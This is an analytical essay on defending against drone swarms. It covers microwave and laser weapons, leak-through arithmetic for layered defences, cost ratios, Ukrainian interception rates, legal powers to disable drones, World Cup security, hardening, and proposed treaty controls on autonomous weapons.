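CBO says a laser may have to keep its beam on a drone for tens of seconds. If each drone takes 20 seconds and the whole group is within range for one minute, one laser can stop at most three drones, however little each shot costs.

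A high-power microwave weapon sends out a pulse that disrupts or destroys a drone's electronics. It can affect several drones at once, including those without a radio link, and Pettyjohn and Campbell consider it the technology most capable of defeating swarms. *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm* (Ruitenberg, 2025) reports that a similar British weapon disabled several drones at once almost instantly. Magyar Hírlap's *Mikrohullám az ukrán fronton* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, adds that the weapon defeated groups of eight, and more than 100 drones across all tests. The British government estimates that each shot costs 10 pence.

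The largest of these results comes from the American company Epirus, whose microwave weapon brought down 49 drones at once in a 2025 demonstration, according to Focus.ua's *Армія США показала мікрохвильову гармату ThinKom проти дронів*. An Epirus weapon also disabled a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable in a US government test that December. Focus.ua notes that the company's videos of such tests show only one drone at a time and never show the truck-mounted weapon working while the truck is moving.

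These results are promising, but governments and manufacturers chose the test conditions. Pettyjohn and Campbell say American tests of counter-drone prototypes create false confidence because they often use unrealistic imitations of enemy drones. Choussat adds that building materials block much of a microwave pulse, so a weapon that protects an open airfield may do little against drones scattered through a city. CBO says the United States is still developing lasers and microwave weapons. Scoles (2026), in *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms*, writes that these weapons may offer a cheaper defence after decades of hype.

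### How many drones get through

Suppose 20 drones attack one building, and the defence stops each of them with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others. On average, one drone gets through. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

A factory might survive one hit, so its owner could be satisfied with this defence. A head of state's bodyguards could not.

Defenders therefore use several layers, so that a drone that gets past one weapon still has to get past the next. If three independent layers each stop 80 percent of drones, the chance that a drone gets past all of them is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. The chance that at least one of the 20 gets through falls to 1 − 0.992²⁰, or about 15 percent.

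The table gives the chance that at least one drone gets through.

| Drones sent | One layer that stops 95% | Three independent layers that each stop 80% | Only one of those three layers works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 4% | 67% |
| 20 | 64% | 15% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | 55% | almost 100% |

The estimate of a 15 percent chance that at least one of 20 drones gets through is too low if the layers fail together. CBO's most complete defence for a military base includes fixed jammers, handheld jammers and interceptors. Both kinds of jammer attack the radio link, so only the interceptors can stop a drone that doesn't use one. If one attack in ten uses such drones, the overall chance that at least one gets through rises from 15 to 23 percent. If three attacks in ten do, it rises to 40 percent. Layers can also fail together because they rely on the same radar, the same power supply or the same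 tired crew.

The table also assumes that the defence works as well against the hundredth drone as against the first. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) applies the salvo equations of the naval analyst Wayne Hughes to cheap drones. In their simplest form, they subtract the number of weapons the defender can stop from the number that arrive.

Suppose a base can engage at most 20 drones before they reach it, and stops 95 percent of those. If 20 drones come, one gets through. If 40 come, 21 get through. Doubling the number of drones therefore raises the share that get through from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. CBO warns that a large enough attack could overwhelm even its most complete defence.

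### What attack and defence cost

The defender's cost for each drone stopped is the price of a shot divided by the chance that it works. Suppose a Shahed costs $35,000. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, so even if it never missed, the defender would spend about 114 times as much as the attacker. An interceptor drone that costs $2,500 and hits half the time costs the defender $5,000 per Shahed stopped, a seventh of the Shahed's price. At the same hit rate, using these interceptors to stop a $500 front-line drone would cost ten times the drone's price.

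Western air forces are looking for cheaper weapons to use against drones. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS* describes a trial, announced in April 2026, in which a British Typhoon fighter fired a small guided rocket at a ground target. Such rockets cost tens of thousands of dollars, while the missiles fighters normally fire at aircraft cost hundreds of thousands or more.

Shooting down a drone can make sense even if the shot costs more than the drone. A $4 million missile is good value if it saves a $50 million power plant. A rich government can also afford to spend far more than a small group does. Stopping ten $500 drones with ten $30,000 rockets costs the government $300,000 and the group $5,000, but $300,000 is a small expense for most defence ministries.

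The cost ratio matters much more when the attacker can keep attacking for months. Russia launched 6,473 attack drones at Ukraine in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). Firing one Patriot missile at each drone would have cost about $26 billion, and Ukraine already has too few of those missiles for faster targets.

In peacetime, the price of a shot matters less than the price of the equipment, because most counter-drone systems will never face an attack. CBO estimates that the most complete defence it considered would cost $74 million for an area five miles square, plus $5 million a year for maintenance. The equipment might need replacing after four or five years. An attacker needs only enough drones for one site, but protecting all 824 military sites in an American government database would cost about $61 billion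 at $74 million each, and would leave stadiums and civilian airports unprotected.

The cost of stopping each drone with a weapon that is cheap to fire also depends on how often the weapon is used. A $10 million microwave weapon, for example, would cost $100,000 per drone if it stopped 100 drones before wearing out, but only $100 per drone if it stopped 100,000. Such weapons therefore favour the defender most where attacks are frequent and come at predictable places, such as around a capital city at war. They help much less in a country at peace, where any of thousands of places might be attacked once.

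### When both sides spend more

Cheaper drones let both sides have more of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, find that when attacker and defender both spend more, the increase often helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their simplest example is a country that builds a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good, because the enemy can go round it. A complete wall costs twice as much but is far more than twice as useful.

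They apply the same idea to software. Suppose a program has ten hidden flaws, and an attacker can use any flaw he finds unless the defender has found it too. If each side finds one flaw at random, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, he has 2.5. If each finds nine, he has 0.9 again, and if each finds all ten, he has none. When both sides increase their effort equally, the attacker benefits while the defender still has many flaws left to find, but the defender benefits once few are left.

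Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee this pattern. A fully defended point must be able to stop an attack. The defender must eventually be able to defend every point fully. Before then, the attacker must be able to exploit the gaps. The attack as a whole must achieve something if, and only if, it succeeds at one or more points.

They doubt that missile defence can meet the second condition. In a standard model, the expected number of missiles that hit the target is

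Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A),

where A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor hits its missile, and Q the chance that a missile that gets past the interceptors hits its target. Suppose there are two interceptors for every missile, P is 80 percent, and every missile that gets through hits. Then 10 missiles produce 0.4 hits on average, 100 produce 4, and 1,000 produce 40. The defender keeps up with the attacker, but the number of hits keeps rising. To stop this, the defender would need something like a wall of interceptors around the target, and so many would get in one another's way.

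Defending drones might be able to stop a large attack, because they can hover, coordinate closely and attack several targets one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call it "plausible but far from certain" that very large numbers of drones would eventually favour the defender. They expect the growth of swarms to help attackers first. They also point out that their result matters less if defenders rely mostly on guns or weapons that cover a whole area. Microwave weapons might count as area weapons, since a single pulse can stop many drones.

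Two simulations suggest that defending drones help little until there are enough of them and their weapons reach far enough. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) simulated 50 drones attacking a valuable target defended by 1 to 70 drones. As the number of defenders increased, the defence changed sharply from failure to success. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), the defenders also needed weapons with a minimum range. With much shorter-range weapons, they did as badly as if the attacking swarm were 10 to 100 times larger. Both results come from simplified equations, and nobody has tested them in battle.

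Whether defending drones can fill the airspace depends on how large it is. Suppose one drone can guard one hectare. A building with grounds covering four hectares would then need four drones, and a city of 400 square kilometres would need 40,000. If each drone can fly only a third of the time because it has to recharge, the building would need 12 and the city 120,000. A government could plausibly reach the point where more drones favour the defender around a parliament, but hardly across a whole city.

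A small group has far less money than a government, but it may still outspend the government at the place it attacks, because the government has to spread its defences across the country while the group can use everything it has in one place.

*Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, by Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, argues that most writing on new military technologies assumes, without checking, that they favour the attacker. The title recalls the British politician Stanley Baldwin's 1932 warning that "the bomber will always get through". Radar and faster fighters later stopped many bombers, but enough got through to destroy large parts of many cities.

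### Thirteen drones in Syria

The attack on two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018 was an early test of defences against a group of drones. *#PutinAtWar*, an analysis by DFRLab, part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, reports that ten improvised drones flew to the Khmeimim airbase and three to the naval base at Tartus. Russia's defence ministry said its forces stopped all 13. It claimed that electronic warfare units took control of six, three of which exploded on landing, and that Pantsir anti-aircraft systems destroyed the other seven. The attackers launched the drones from up to 100 kilometres away, according to the Jamestown Foundation, which attributes the result to early detection.

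The claim that the base stopped every drone comes only from the Russian ministry. Defense Update, a military news site, reported soon afterwards that some of the drones had reached the edge of the base, and that machine guns as well as Pantsirs had shot down three. Bellingcat's *The Poor Man's Air Force?* (2018), an independent investigation, found a video from a local Facebook group that reportedly shows the attack. The video supports the claim that the base fired at something, but doesn't confirm that every drone was stopped.

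Even if the score is accurate, 13 drones are too few to show that a defence is nearly perfect. A defence that stops 95 percent of drones would stop 13 in a row about half the time, and one that stops 80 percent would do so about one time in 18. The result is therefore good evidence that the defence stops more than half of drones, but weak evidence that it stops more than 90 percent.

According to the Russian account, electronic attack stopped six of the 13 drones and Pantsirs stopped the other seven. If the six had not been vulnerable to electronic attack, the Pantsirs would have had to stop all 13. This drone attack doesn't show whether they could have done that.

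### Interception rates in Ukraine

Ukraine provides far more data. The General Staff of its armed forces publishes the interception rate, the share of attacking drones that the defenders stop. The attacking drones are mostly long-range ones that Russia sends against cities and industry, including propeller-driven Shaheds and faster jet-powered ones.

| Period in 2026 | Drones launched | All drones stopped | Jet-powered drones stopped | Other drones stopped |
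|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 6,473 | 75% | 66% | 89% |
| 22–28 November | about 1,900 | 83% | 77% | 91% |
| Night of 28–29 November | 140 | 72% | 59% | 98% |

The October figures come from the UA.News report on that month, and the weekly ones from its *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones in one week*. The last row uses an air force count in UA.News' *On the night of November 29, air defense forces shot down* (2026). Some drones were still flying when the air force made that count, so the final rate may have been higher.

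In October the leak-through was 11 percent for conventional drones and 34 percent for jet-powered ones, so Russia roughly tripled it by switching to a faster drone, without having to send more. Together with the overall total, these rates imply that Russia launched about 3,900 jet-powered drones that month. They made up about 60 percent of the drones launched but more than 80 percent of those that the defenders failed to stop.

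The weekly and October rows aren't quite comparable because the November totals include decoys, cheap drones that Russia sends to distract the defenders, and the October total does not. Shooting down decoys raises the interception rate but uses up ammunition. The General Staff counted 4,859 drones stopped in October. UNN's *Ukraine's Defense Forces destroyed more than 8,000 aerial targets in October* (2026) reports that the air force counted 7,143, including decoys, which probably explain most of the gap. The two sources' totals for jet-powered drones, which the air force listed separately, are much closer, at roughly 2,600 and 2,688.

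UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* (2026) gives a higher estimate, quoting Bohdan Dolintse, a Ukrainian aviation expert, as saying the defenders stop 95 to 99 percent of conventional drones. That would fit the last row of the table but not the monthly or weekly rates.

Even if Ukraine exaggerates somewhat, these figures show that a well-practised defence can stop most drones in a very large attack. But when the attacker has thousands of drones, many get through even if the defenders stop a high proportion. In October the defenders failed to stop about 1,600, or 52 a day. Some of these would have crashed or missed, while falling wreckage from some of the drones that were shot down still caused damage.

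Russia also concentrates its attacks. On the night of 9 July 2025 it launched 728 drones and 13 missiles, mostly at Kyiv. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* interprets such attacks as attempts to saturate the defences. If the defences had intercepted 90 percent of the drones, about 73 would have got through.

A country that isn't used to such attacks would probably shoot down a smaller share of drones than Ukraine does. About 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland in September 2025, and NATO forces shot down only four, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense*. Ukrainian defenders also get several chances to shoot down a drone that flies hundreds of kilometres to its target, but they would get far fewer if somebody launched it from a mile away.

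Ukraine publishes no comparable rate for the small, short-range drones that a terrorist is most likely to use. The air force said that Ukrainian forces neutralised more than 43,000 tactical drones in October, but did not say how many Russia had launched. If Russia still made about two million first-person-view drones a year, as it did in 2025, 43,000 would be roughly a quarter of a month's production. This comparison is rough because the count may include other types of drone and many drones never take off.

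### What a winning defence would look like

An attacker cares about the cost of getting one drone through, which is the price of a drone divided by the leak-through (the share of drones that get through). At $35,000 each and the October leak-through of 11 percent, Russia spends about $318,000 for each conventional Shahed that gets through. A jet-powered drone with a leak-through of 34 percent is better value if it costs less than about $108,000. If Ukraine could stop 99 percent of conventional drones, as Dolintse suggests, Russia would have to spend $3.5 million for each one that got through, and a missile might then be better value. The clearest sign that defence was winning would be a continued rise in this cost, with attackers switching from drones to other weapons.

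The time defenders take to catch up with a new drone is a better measure of their progress than the interception rate for old drones, because attackers replace old models. Ukraine stopped nearly 60 percent of Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 drones over a three-month period, and up to 80 percent in single attacks. If it reaches 90 percent against jet-powered drones in general before Russia introduces something harder to stop, defence is gaining. Slow purchasing makes it difficult to catch up. Shephard Media's *Armed forces race to keep counter-UAS defences up to date* (2026) warns that the drones may already have changed by the time the British Army receives new detectors in April 2027.

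Independent testers of microwave weapons should choose the attacking drones and not tell the defenders what to expect. The tests should include drones without a radio link and take place among buildings as well as on open ground. If the weapons stopped nearly all of a group of several hundred drones under those conditions, attackers would gain much less from sending large numbers. The testers should also send birds, hobby drones and ordinary aircraft through the same airspace, because a defence that shoots at everything could not protect an airport.

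In countries at peace, the price of protecting a place matters as much as the interception rate. If the cost of CBO's most complete defence fell from $74 million to $1 million, a government could protect 74 places for the current price of protecting one. Until then, an attacker who doesn't care which place he hits can usually find one with no counter-drone system.

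## How cities, infrastructure and people are protected

A counter-drone crew at an airbase has one known place to defend, but a government has thousands, and the attacker chooses among them. Suppose the government installs a defence that stops 95 percent of drones at 100 of its 1,500 most important sites. An attacker who picks one of the 1,500 at random has a 1 in 15 chance of picking a defended site, so on average the defence will stop only about 6 percent of the drones. If the attacker first checks which sites are defended, the defence may stop none.

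### What it would cost to cover a national list

France has published enough figures for a rough estimate. Boursorama's *La France à marche forcée pour protéger ses sites sensibles*, an AFP report from April 2026, quotes an official in the French prime minister's defence and security secretariat. He said that a basic counter-drone system can cost about €500,000 and that the price can quickly reach several million. According to Boursorama's *Loi de programmation militaire*, just over 300 operators run the country's 1,500 vital sites, such as airports and power stations. One basic system at each site would therefore cost

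1,500 × €500,000 = €750 million.

At €3 million per site, the total would be €4.5 billion. France could afford that, since it is about 1 percent of the €436 billion the government plans to spend on its armed forces by the end of the decade. But a basic €500,000 system would cost less than a hundredth of the $74 million CBO estimated for its most complete defence of a military base, so it would presumably stop far fewer drones.

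Operators may find it harder to recruit crews than to find the money. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five people working 35 hours each. Covering all 1,500 sites would take 7,500 people. If each costs €40,000 a year to employ, the total spent on crews would exceed the cost of the basic equipment within three years. An executive at one operator told AFP that the guards at its sites barely earn the minimum wage, and asked whether he was now supposed to tell them to spot a drone and bring it down. A manager at CS Group, which sells counter-drone systems, said that operators were all rather reluctant to invest in something that would earn them nothing.

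Protecting every site on the list would still leave out schools, markets and homes. This matters a great deal if the attacker wants to kill people at random, though little if the goal is to cut off a city's electricity.

### Who may disable a drone

People who have the equipment to stop a drone may not be legally allowed to use it. EconoTimes' *France Sets Limits on Drone Defense as Germany, Austria Weigh New Powers* (2026) reports that, according to the European Commission, operators of critical infrastructure generally lack the legal power to disable drones, so some can detect an approaching threat but can't lawfully stop it.

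France changed this with a law of 16 August 2026, published in the state gazette, the Journal officiel (2026). Article 25 lets operators of vital sites, or their security contractors, disable a drone that poses an imminent threat to the site or is about to enter a prohibited zone around it. The prime minister designates the operators, and the state must approve a protection plan for each site. A separate permit specifies the devices, the area where guards may use them, and any contractor. The guards need special training, and the operator must report each use without delay to the police and the state's local representative.

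In parliament, the left-wing deputy Aurélien Saintoul argued that only public officials should have this power. The armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, replied that private guards already protect most of these sites. The law limits the risk by letting guards act only above the site and its immediate surroundings. This also leaves them little time, because a drone flying at 60 miles an hour covers the last 500 metres in about 19 seconds.

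In December 2025, the US Congress gave state and local police, rather than companies, the power to jam or seize drones until the end of 2031. Police could previously detect suspicious flights but risked breaking federal law if they stopped a drone in these ways (Arellano, *SAFER SKIES Act Gives States Power To Block Drone Risks*, 2026). *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes two certificates for officers. The first requires an online course and qualifies them to detect drones and warn their pilots. The second qualifies them to disable drones and generally requires two weeks at an FBI training centre in Alabama.

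By 1 July 2026, the centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies. If each works 40 hours a week, they could staff 14 or 15 posts around the clock nationwide. Federal agents have their own powers, but they can't cover every site either. In October, 29 governors asked for more training (Walsh, 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*).

American companies still depend on these officers because the federal rule, the Department of Justice's *28 CFR Part 124*, excludes contractors and requires the certified officer to operate the device personally. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026) that the single training centre is a bottleneck. It also says the rule leaves unclear whether a company may even use radio receivers to detect drones over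 its own plant.

British law is closer to the American model. The UK Ministry of Defence's *New powers for Defence personnel to defeat drones*, a press release from February 2026, explains that at the time only the police and certain other agencies could interfere with drones to prevent crime. The Armed Forces Bill would let authorised defence personnel stop a drone that threatens a defence site without calling the police, but other sites, such as power stations and stadiums, would still have to rely on the police. Forces News' *Armed Forces Bill* reports that the government later lost a House of Lords vote on the bill, over military housing.

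Germany's interior ministry said in September 2026 that officials were discussing a bill to let private operators take active measures against drones, according to EconoTimes. The French general Fabien Mandon wants operators to have their own defences because the army can't cover every site, while the head of Finland's electricity grid operator thinks the authorities and the armed forces should remain responsible for defence.

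One practical advantage of the French system is that a trained guard may already be at the site when the drone arrives, while a certified American officer would be there only by chance or because somebody expected trouble. But as more people get permission to disable drones, there will be more mistakes, and some will hurt people on the ground.

### Falling debris, jammed signals and liability

A drone that stops working over a city, unlike one over an empty airfield, may land on somebody. Without air resistance, an object that falls 100 metres hits the ground at almost 100 miles an hour, and a drone that carries explosives may still explode when it lands. The operator's executive who worried about his guards also asked AFP how anyone could ensure that a disabled drone wouldn't fall on a worker, a dangerous installation or houses.

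Jamming can also disrupt other people's radio links, such as phone calls or aircraft navigation signals. In July 2026 the FCC (2026), which regulates American airwaves, waived some of its rules to help police use counter-drone equipment. CTIA, which represents the mobile phone industry, has asked the FCC to reconsider four counter-drone actions, arguing that one of them departs from the regulator's own interpretation of jamming (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions*, 2026).

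The American rule requires officers to weigh these dangers and forbids them to disable a drone if that would put the public at greater risk than the drone does. The right choice depends heavily on how likely the drone is to be armed, which an officer may have only seconds to judge. Suppose disabling a drone over a crowd has a one in 1,000 chance of killing a bystander, and an armed drone would kill ten people. If one stray drone in 100,000 is armed, leaving it alone would result in 0.0001 deaths on average and disabling it would result in 0.001, so the officer should leave it alone. If something about the drone raises the chance to one in 1,000, leaving it alone would result in 0.01 deaths on average, so the officer should disable it.

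If debris injures somebody and the attacker is unknown or abroad, the victim would probably seek compensation from whoever disabled the drone. Article 25 of the French law has no rule on who pays in that case. The American rule exempts officers who comply with it from several federal criminal laws, including the one against destroying aircraft. It also lets them act despite state and local laws, and courts may have to decide whether this blocks a bystander's claim for compensation. An officer who ignores the rule can't count on its protection. The risk of liability gives defenders a reason to hesitate, which helps protect hobbyists' drones but can also delay the response to an attack.

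### The 2026 World Cup

Large events are easier to protect than cities because organisers know the time and place in advance. The United States hosted 78 matches of the football World Cup in June and July 2026, and ABC News' *All 78 World Cup matches have counter-drone technology* (2026) reports that every one had counter-drone equipment. On match days, the authorities banned all unauthorised flights within three nautical miles of the stadium. Offenders risked penalties of up to $100,000, according to Holland & Knight's *Drones And National Security* (2026). The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Successful Counter-Drone Efforts Helped Keep Millions of Fans Safe* (2026) reports that the government issued nearly 250 flight restrictions, covering stadiums, team hotels, training grounds and fan festivals.

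Many people flew drones there anyway. About halfway through the tournament, the authorities had detected drones 1,139 times and disabled more than 300. NDTV's *Over 1,000 Drones Detected Near World Cup Stadiums, 300 Neutralized* (2026) quotes Andrew Giuliani, the White House official in charge of the tournament, as saying that they did so without force, though he didn't explain how. By 15 July the FBI had detected nearly 1,600 illegal drones, and it seized more than 700 over the whole event, according to Police1's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026). The FBI's director reported no major security incidents. By comparison, the French authorities detected more than 350 drone incursions and made 81 arrests during the 2024 Paris Olympics.

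These totals are good evidence that a well-funded operation can find and confiscate many drones, but weak evidence of how well it would stop attacks, because most of the pilots were probably fans or hobbyists who had ignored the ban. The FBI ended up with fewer than half of the detected drones, which matters little if the rest were taking photographs. Teams on the ground helped enforce the ban, but a pilot near the stadium is much easier to catch than one in another country, and an autonomous weapon might have no pilot to find.

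The most serious threat that summer was an alleged plot to use drones with explosives near a martial arts event at the White House on 14 June. The FBI said it had foiled the plan, so investigators may have done more to protect people there than any jammer could have.

The government dedicated several hundred million dollars to counter-drone work for the tournament. If the figure was $300 million, that is about $3.8 million per match, and protecting 1,000 ordinary matches at the same rate would cost $3.8 billion. The actual cost would be lower because police can reuse much of the equipment, but the FBI also had 5,000 agents working during the tournament and couldn't spare them every weekend.

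### Nets, shelters and spare transformers

Hardening works even if nobody detects the drone or has permission to disable it. A net stops a small drone before it reaches its target, so any explosion happens further away. Nets are cheap and work at night, but a large drone may tear through one, and the blast or fragments from a smaller drone may still do damage.

Russia's bombers were parked in the open when Ukraine attacked them in June 2025. A shelter with a solid roof and doors protects aircraft much better and hides them from view, but they are exposed whenever they come out. Concrete shelters are also expensive, and ordinary hangars may keep out a small drone but not a heavy one.

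The Royal Air Force now moves some aircraft into hangars overnight and plans to put nets around others, according to a Sky News report cited by UNN. Britain is spending £470 million on security at its military sites, including fences, surveillance and counter-drone equipment. The Ministry of Defence had already announced more than £200 million for counter-drone systems in a single year, and the two sums may overlap. Flights are restricted over fifty defence sites, and the government expects to restrict them over another 170 in December, according to *Restricted airspace now covers fifty defence sites* (Allison, 2026). Spread evenly over those 220 sites, £470 million comes to about £2.1 million each.

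Flight restrictions won't stop an attacker, but they keep law-abiding hobbyists away, so any drone still flying in a restricted area is more suspicious. *Glaring Holes In UK Air Defense Take Center Stage* (Newdick, 2026) describes a proposal by the opposition Conservatives for a network that would defend critical infrastructure as well as bases.

Dispersal reduces what one attack can destroy. If an attack destroys half the aircraft at one base, an air force with 20 aircraft loses ten if they are all there, but only two or three if they are spread evenly over four bases. But the air force then needs guards, fuel and mechanics at all four bases, and an attacker with enough drones could attack them all at once.

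Spare parts are especially useful against an attacker who can choose among many targets. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission, can take more than a year to replace without a spare. Suppose a country has 100 similar transformers. To protect them with counter-drone systems, it must equip all 100 sites, because it doesn't know which one will be attacked. Five spares in a central store can replace any five that are destroyed, and they are also useful after a storm or fire.

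Spare transformers can make a blackout much shorter, but they don't prevent it. A spare has to match the one it replaces, and moving a machine that weighs hundreds of tonnes is slow. A country with five spares would have to wait for a factory to build another after a sixth attack. Spares also work only for equipment, since a person can't be replaced.

### Public figures

Bodyguards can protect a politician from most small drones by having the speech moved indoors, where walls and a roof stop them. Guards can also watch a few doors more easily than the whole sky. If the event has to be outdoors, a roof or transparent screens around the speaker can keep a small drone at a distance. The guards can also keep the politician's route and exact timing secret, so an attacker doesn't know where and when to send drones.

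None of this protects the crowd waiting outside, and the speaker still has to travel to and from the building. The alleged White House plot concerned an event on the South Lawn, where thousands of people can't easily hide behind screens. Moving all such events indoors would make assassination harder, but voters would also find it harder to meet the people they elect. Candidates for local councils have to knock on doors without bodyguards, and can't speak from a studio for a month as a president can.

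### Whether protection moves attacks elsewhere

Critics can object that this kind of protection makes a few important places and people safer by diverting attackers to everyone else. Whether that happens depends on what else the attacker would be willing to hit.

Suppose a terrorist could kill 100 people at a stadium or ten at a street market, and either attack would succeed half the time. He chooses the stadium, where he can expect to kill 50. If a new defence cuts his chance of success there to 2 percent, he can expect to kill two at the stadium and five at the market, so he goes to the market. The expected number of deaths has fallen from 50 to five, but the people now at risk are those at the market, whom he would not have attacked before. Cutting his chance at the stadium further, to 1 percent, would not save anyone, because he would already have switched to the market.

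Defending a stadium would achieve almost nothing if an attacker could kill 100 people at an undefended railway station instead. Protection therefore helps most when the attacker has no equally attractive alternative, as when the target is a head of state or one of a few large transformers. It helps least against someone who wants to kill strangers with a handful of drones, because he can easily find another crowd.

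Some attackers won't switch to an unrelated target. A man who wants to kill a particular judge gains nothing by killing a stranger. If she is guarded, he may try a rifle, wait until she goes on holiday, or attack her family. Guarding her therefore doesn't remove the danger, but it doesn't shift the danger to strangers. The same would be true of an AI system with the goal of killing one person.

An attacker may also hit something near the defended place. Nick Timothy, a British member of parliament, has warned about a solar and battery plant under construction 2.5 kilometres from RAF Mildenhall, an airbase in his region. He told the *Financial Times* the Ministry of Defence had admitted to him that it hadn't considered sabotage or arson when planners consulted it about the plant.

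Secrecy can reduce the shift of attacks to undefended sites. France doesn't publish its list of vital sites, and the Journal officiel prints only the title of the order that names the operators who may disable drones. If an attacker can't tell which third of the sites have a defence, he has to allow for one at every site, so the undefended sites gain some protection too. Secrecy works better for a jammer in a shed than for a large radar or a net, which anyone can see from the road.

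Governments can also pay for protections that help wherever an attack happens, such as spare transformers, ambulance crews and detectives. These give an attacker no reason to prefer one town to another. Detectives may stop an attack before the attacker has chosen a target, while spare transformers and ambulance crews only limit the harm afterwards.

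## Whether the weapons can be controlled before they are launched

Guards, nets and spare transformers limit the harm attackers can do with drones they already have. Governments can also try to keep attackers from getting drones, or at least from getting thousands of them. People who think this is possible often point to chemical weapons, which are rare even though the knowledge needed to make them is public.

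### The comparison with chemical weapons

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Russell explained that governments list chemical weapons ingredients, and buyers must pass a check, explain what the chemicals are for and account for the quantity. The Syrian government had to set up several shell companies to get what it needed for a large arsenal. The controls made this harder and gave other countries more chances to notice, though they didn't stop it.

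The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has 193 members. By July 2023 they had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. The convention also allows for ordinary industry. A plant that makes the most widely traded chemicals on its lists has to report its production only if it exceeds 30 tonnes a year. A drone treaty could similarly register large factories and exempt hobbyists.

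The comparison works less well for goods with everyday uses. Using chlorine as a weapon is illegal, but it isn't on the convention's lists because water companies need it. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and international inspectors later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on populated areas. Small drones are more like chlorine than nerve gas, since farmers, builders and photographers buy them. The software has everyday uses too. *Warfare* points out that weapons and self-driving cars rely on very similar computer vision, so a company that improves its cars may also help weapon makers.

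The number of drones also makes control difficult. Russia and Ukraine together made about five million first-person-view drones in 2025. Inspectors who could account for 98 percent of them would still lose track of 100,000, the number in Russell's worst case. Most of these drones need pilots, but new software could remove that need.

Armies would also give up much more by accepting limits on drones than they did by giving up chemical weapons. Kallenborn said on the podcast that they gave up chemical weapons partly because the weapons weren't very useful, since the wind could blow the gas back over their own troops. Drones, by contrast, now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine.

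Russell thinks the major powers have a selfish reason to accept limits anyway. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme partly because his advisers warned that such weapons were cheap, would spread quickly and would end up aimed at American civilians. Russell believes the same is true of swarms. But he notes that the treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing it. He accepts that a treaty nobody can verify may not be in America's interest.

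### A firing circuit and a count of control stations

A change of software can turn a drone that a person steers into an autonomous weapon. Chemical weapons inspectors don't face this problem with nerve gas. Russell thinks inspecting the software is technically possible but calls it a non-starter, because the owner can so easily change the software afterwards. He would rather have inspectors check the hardware.

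He first proposes that the weapon's firing circuit have no physical connection to the onboard computer. The computer could still process images and navigate, but only a command from a remote operator could fire the weapon. An inspector could open a sample of weapons and look for a connection without reading any code. This would show how the factory builds the weapon, though not what its owner might do to it later. But rewiring 100,000 weapons at one hour each would take about 50 people a full year, whereas a software update could change them all overnight.

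Russell himself pointed out the main gap, which is that a government could leave the weapons unchanged and replace the person at the control station with an AI system. The weapons would then depend on a radio link, which would make them slower and easier to jam, but no person would be choosing the victims.

He therefore also proposes a fixed ratio between weapons and human control stations. He said that a country with a couple of hundred million weapons and five control stations clearly doesn't intend people to control the weapons. Inspectors could count the weapons and stations, but they would also have to count trained operators, because a country could leave stations empty or put AI systems in them.

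The ratio of drones to pilot stations is hard to set because drones are expendable. Suppose the pilot at each station uses up five drones a day and the army keeps a month's supply. The army then needs 150 drones per station. A treaty that allowed this would let an army with 1,000 stations own 150,000 drones, all of them legitimately meant for pilots to fly. The ratio could still be used to detect a stock far larger than pilots need, but the stock they need in a war could be large enough to destroy a city.

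The separate firing circuit is also less attractive to armies than it was in 2021. Pilots in Ukraine often lose contact with their drones just before impact, so a remote command to fire might not arrive. The proposal suits a gun better than a drone that explodes on impact, because that drone attacks whatever its computer steers it into. A treaty would probably have to exempt defences like the Phalanx gun, which fire by themselves.

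Russell called the two measures an absolute minimum and thought a treaty would probably need others. Kallenborn was more optimistic about swarms, saying that anyone who sees 10,000 drones flying together can infer that the swarm is highly autonomous. This could help governments punish a country that broke a treaty, but they would have the evidence only after the launch.

### The United Nations talks

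Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. The treaty has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In November 2026 they met in Geneva for a review conference, held every five years. They considered the expert group's September report, which set out elements of a possible agreement, including the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, but left open whether the agreement would be binding. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that these elements created no new legal obligations.

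Most governments wanted to go further. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 members of the convention, just over half the total membership. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, formally proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Campaigners wanted the negotiations finished within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

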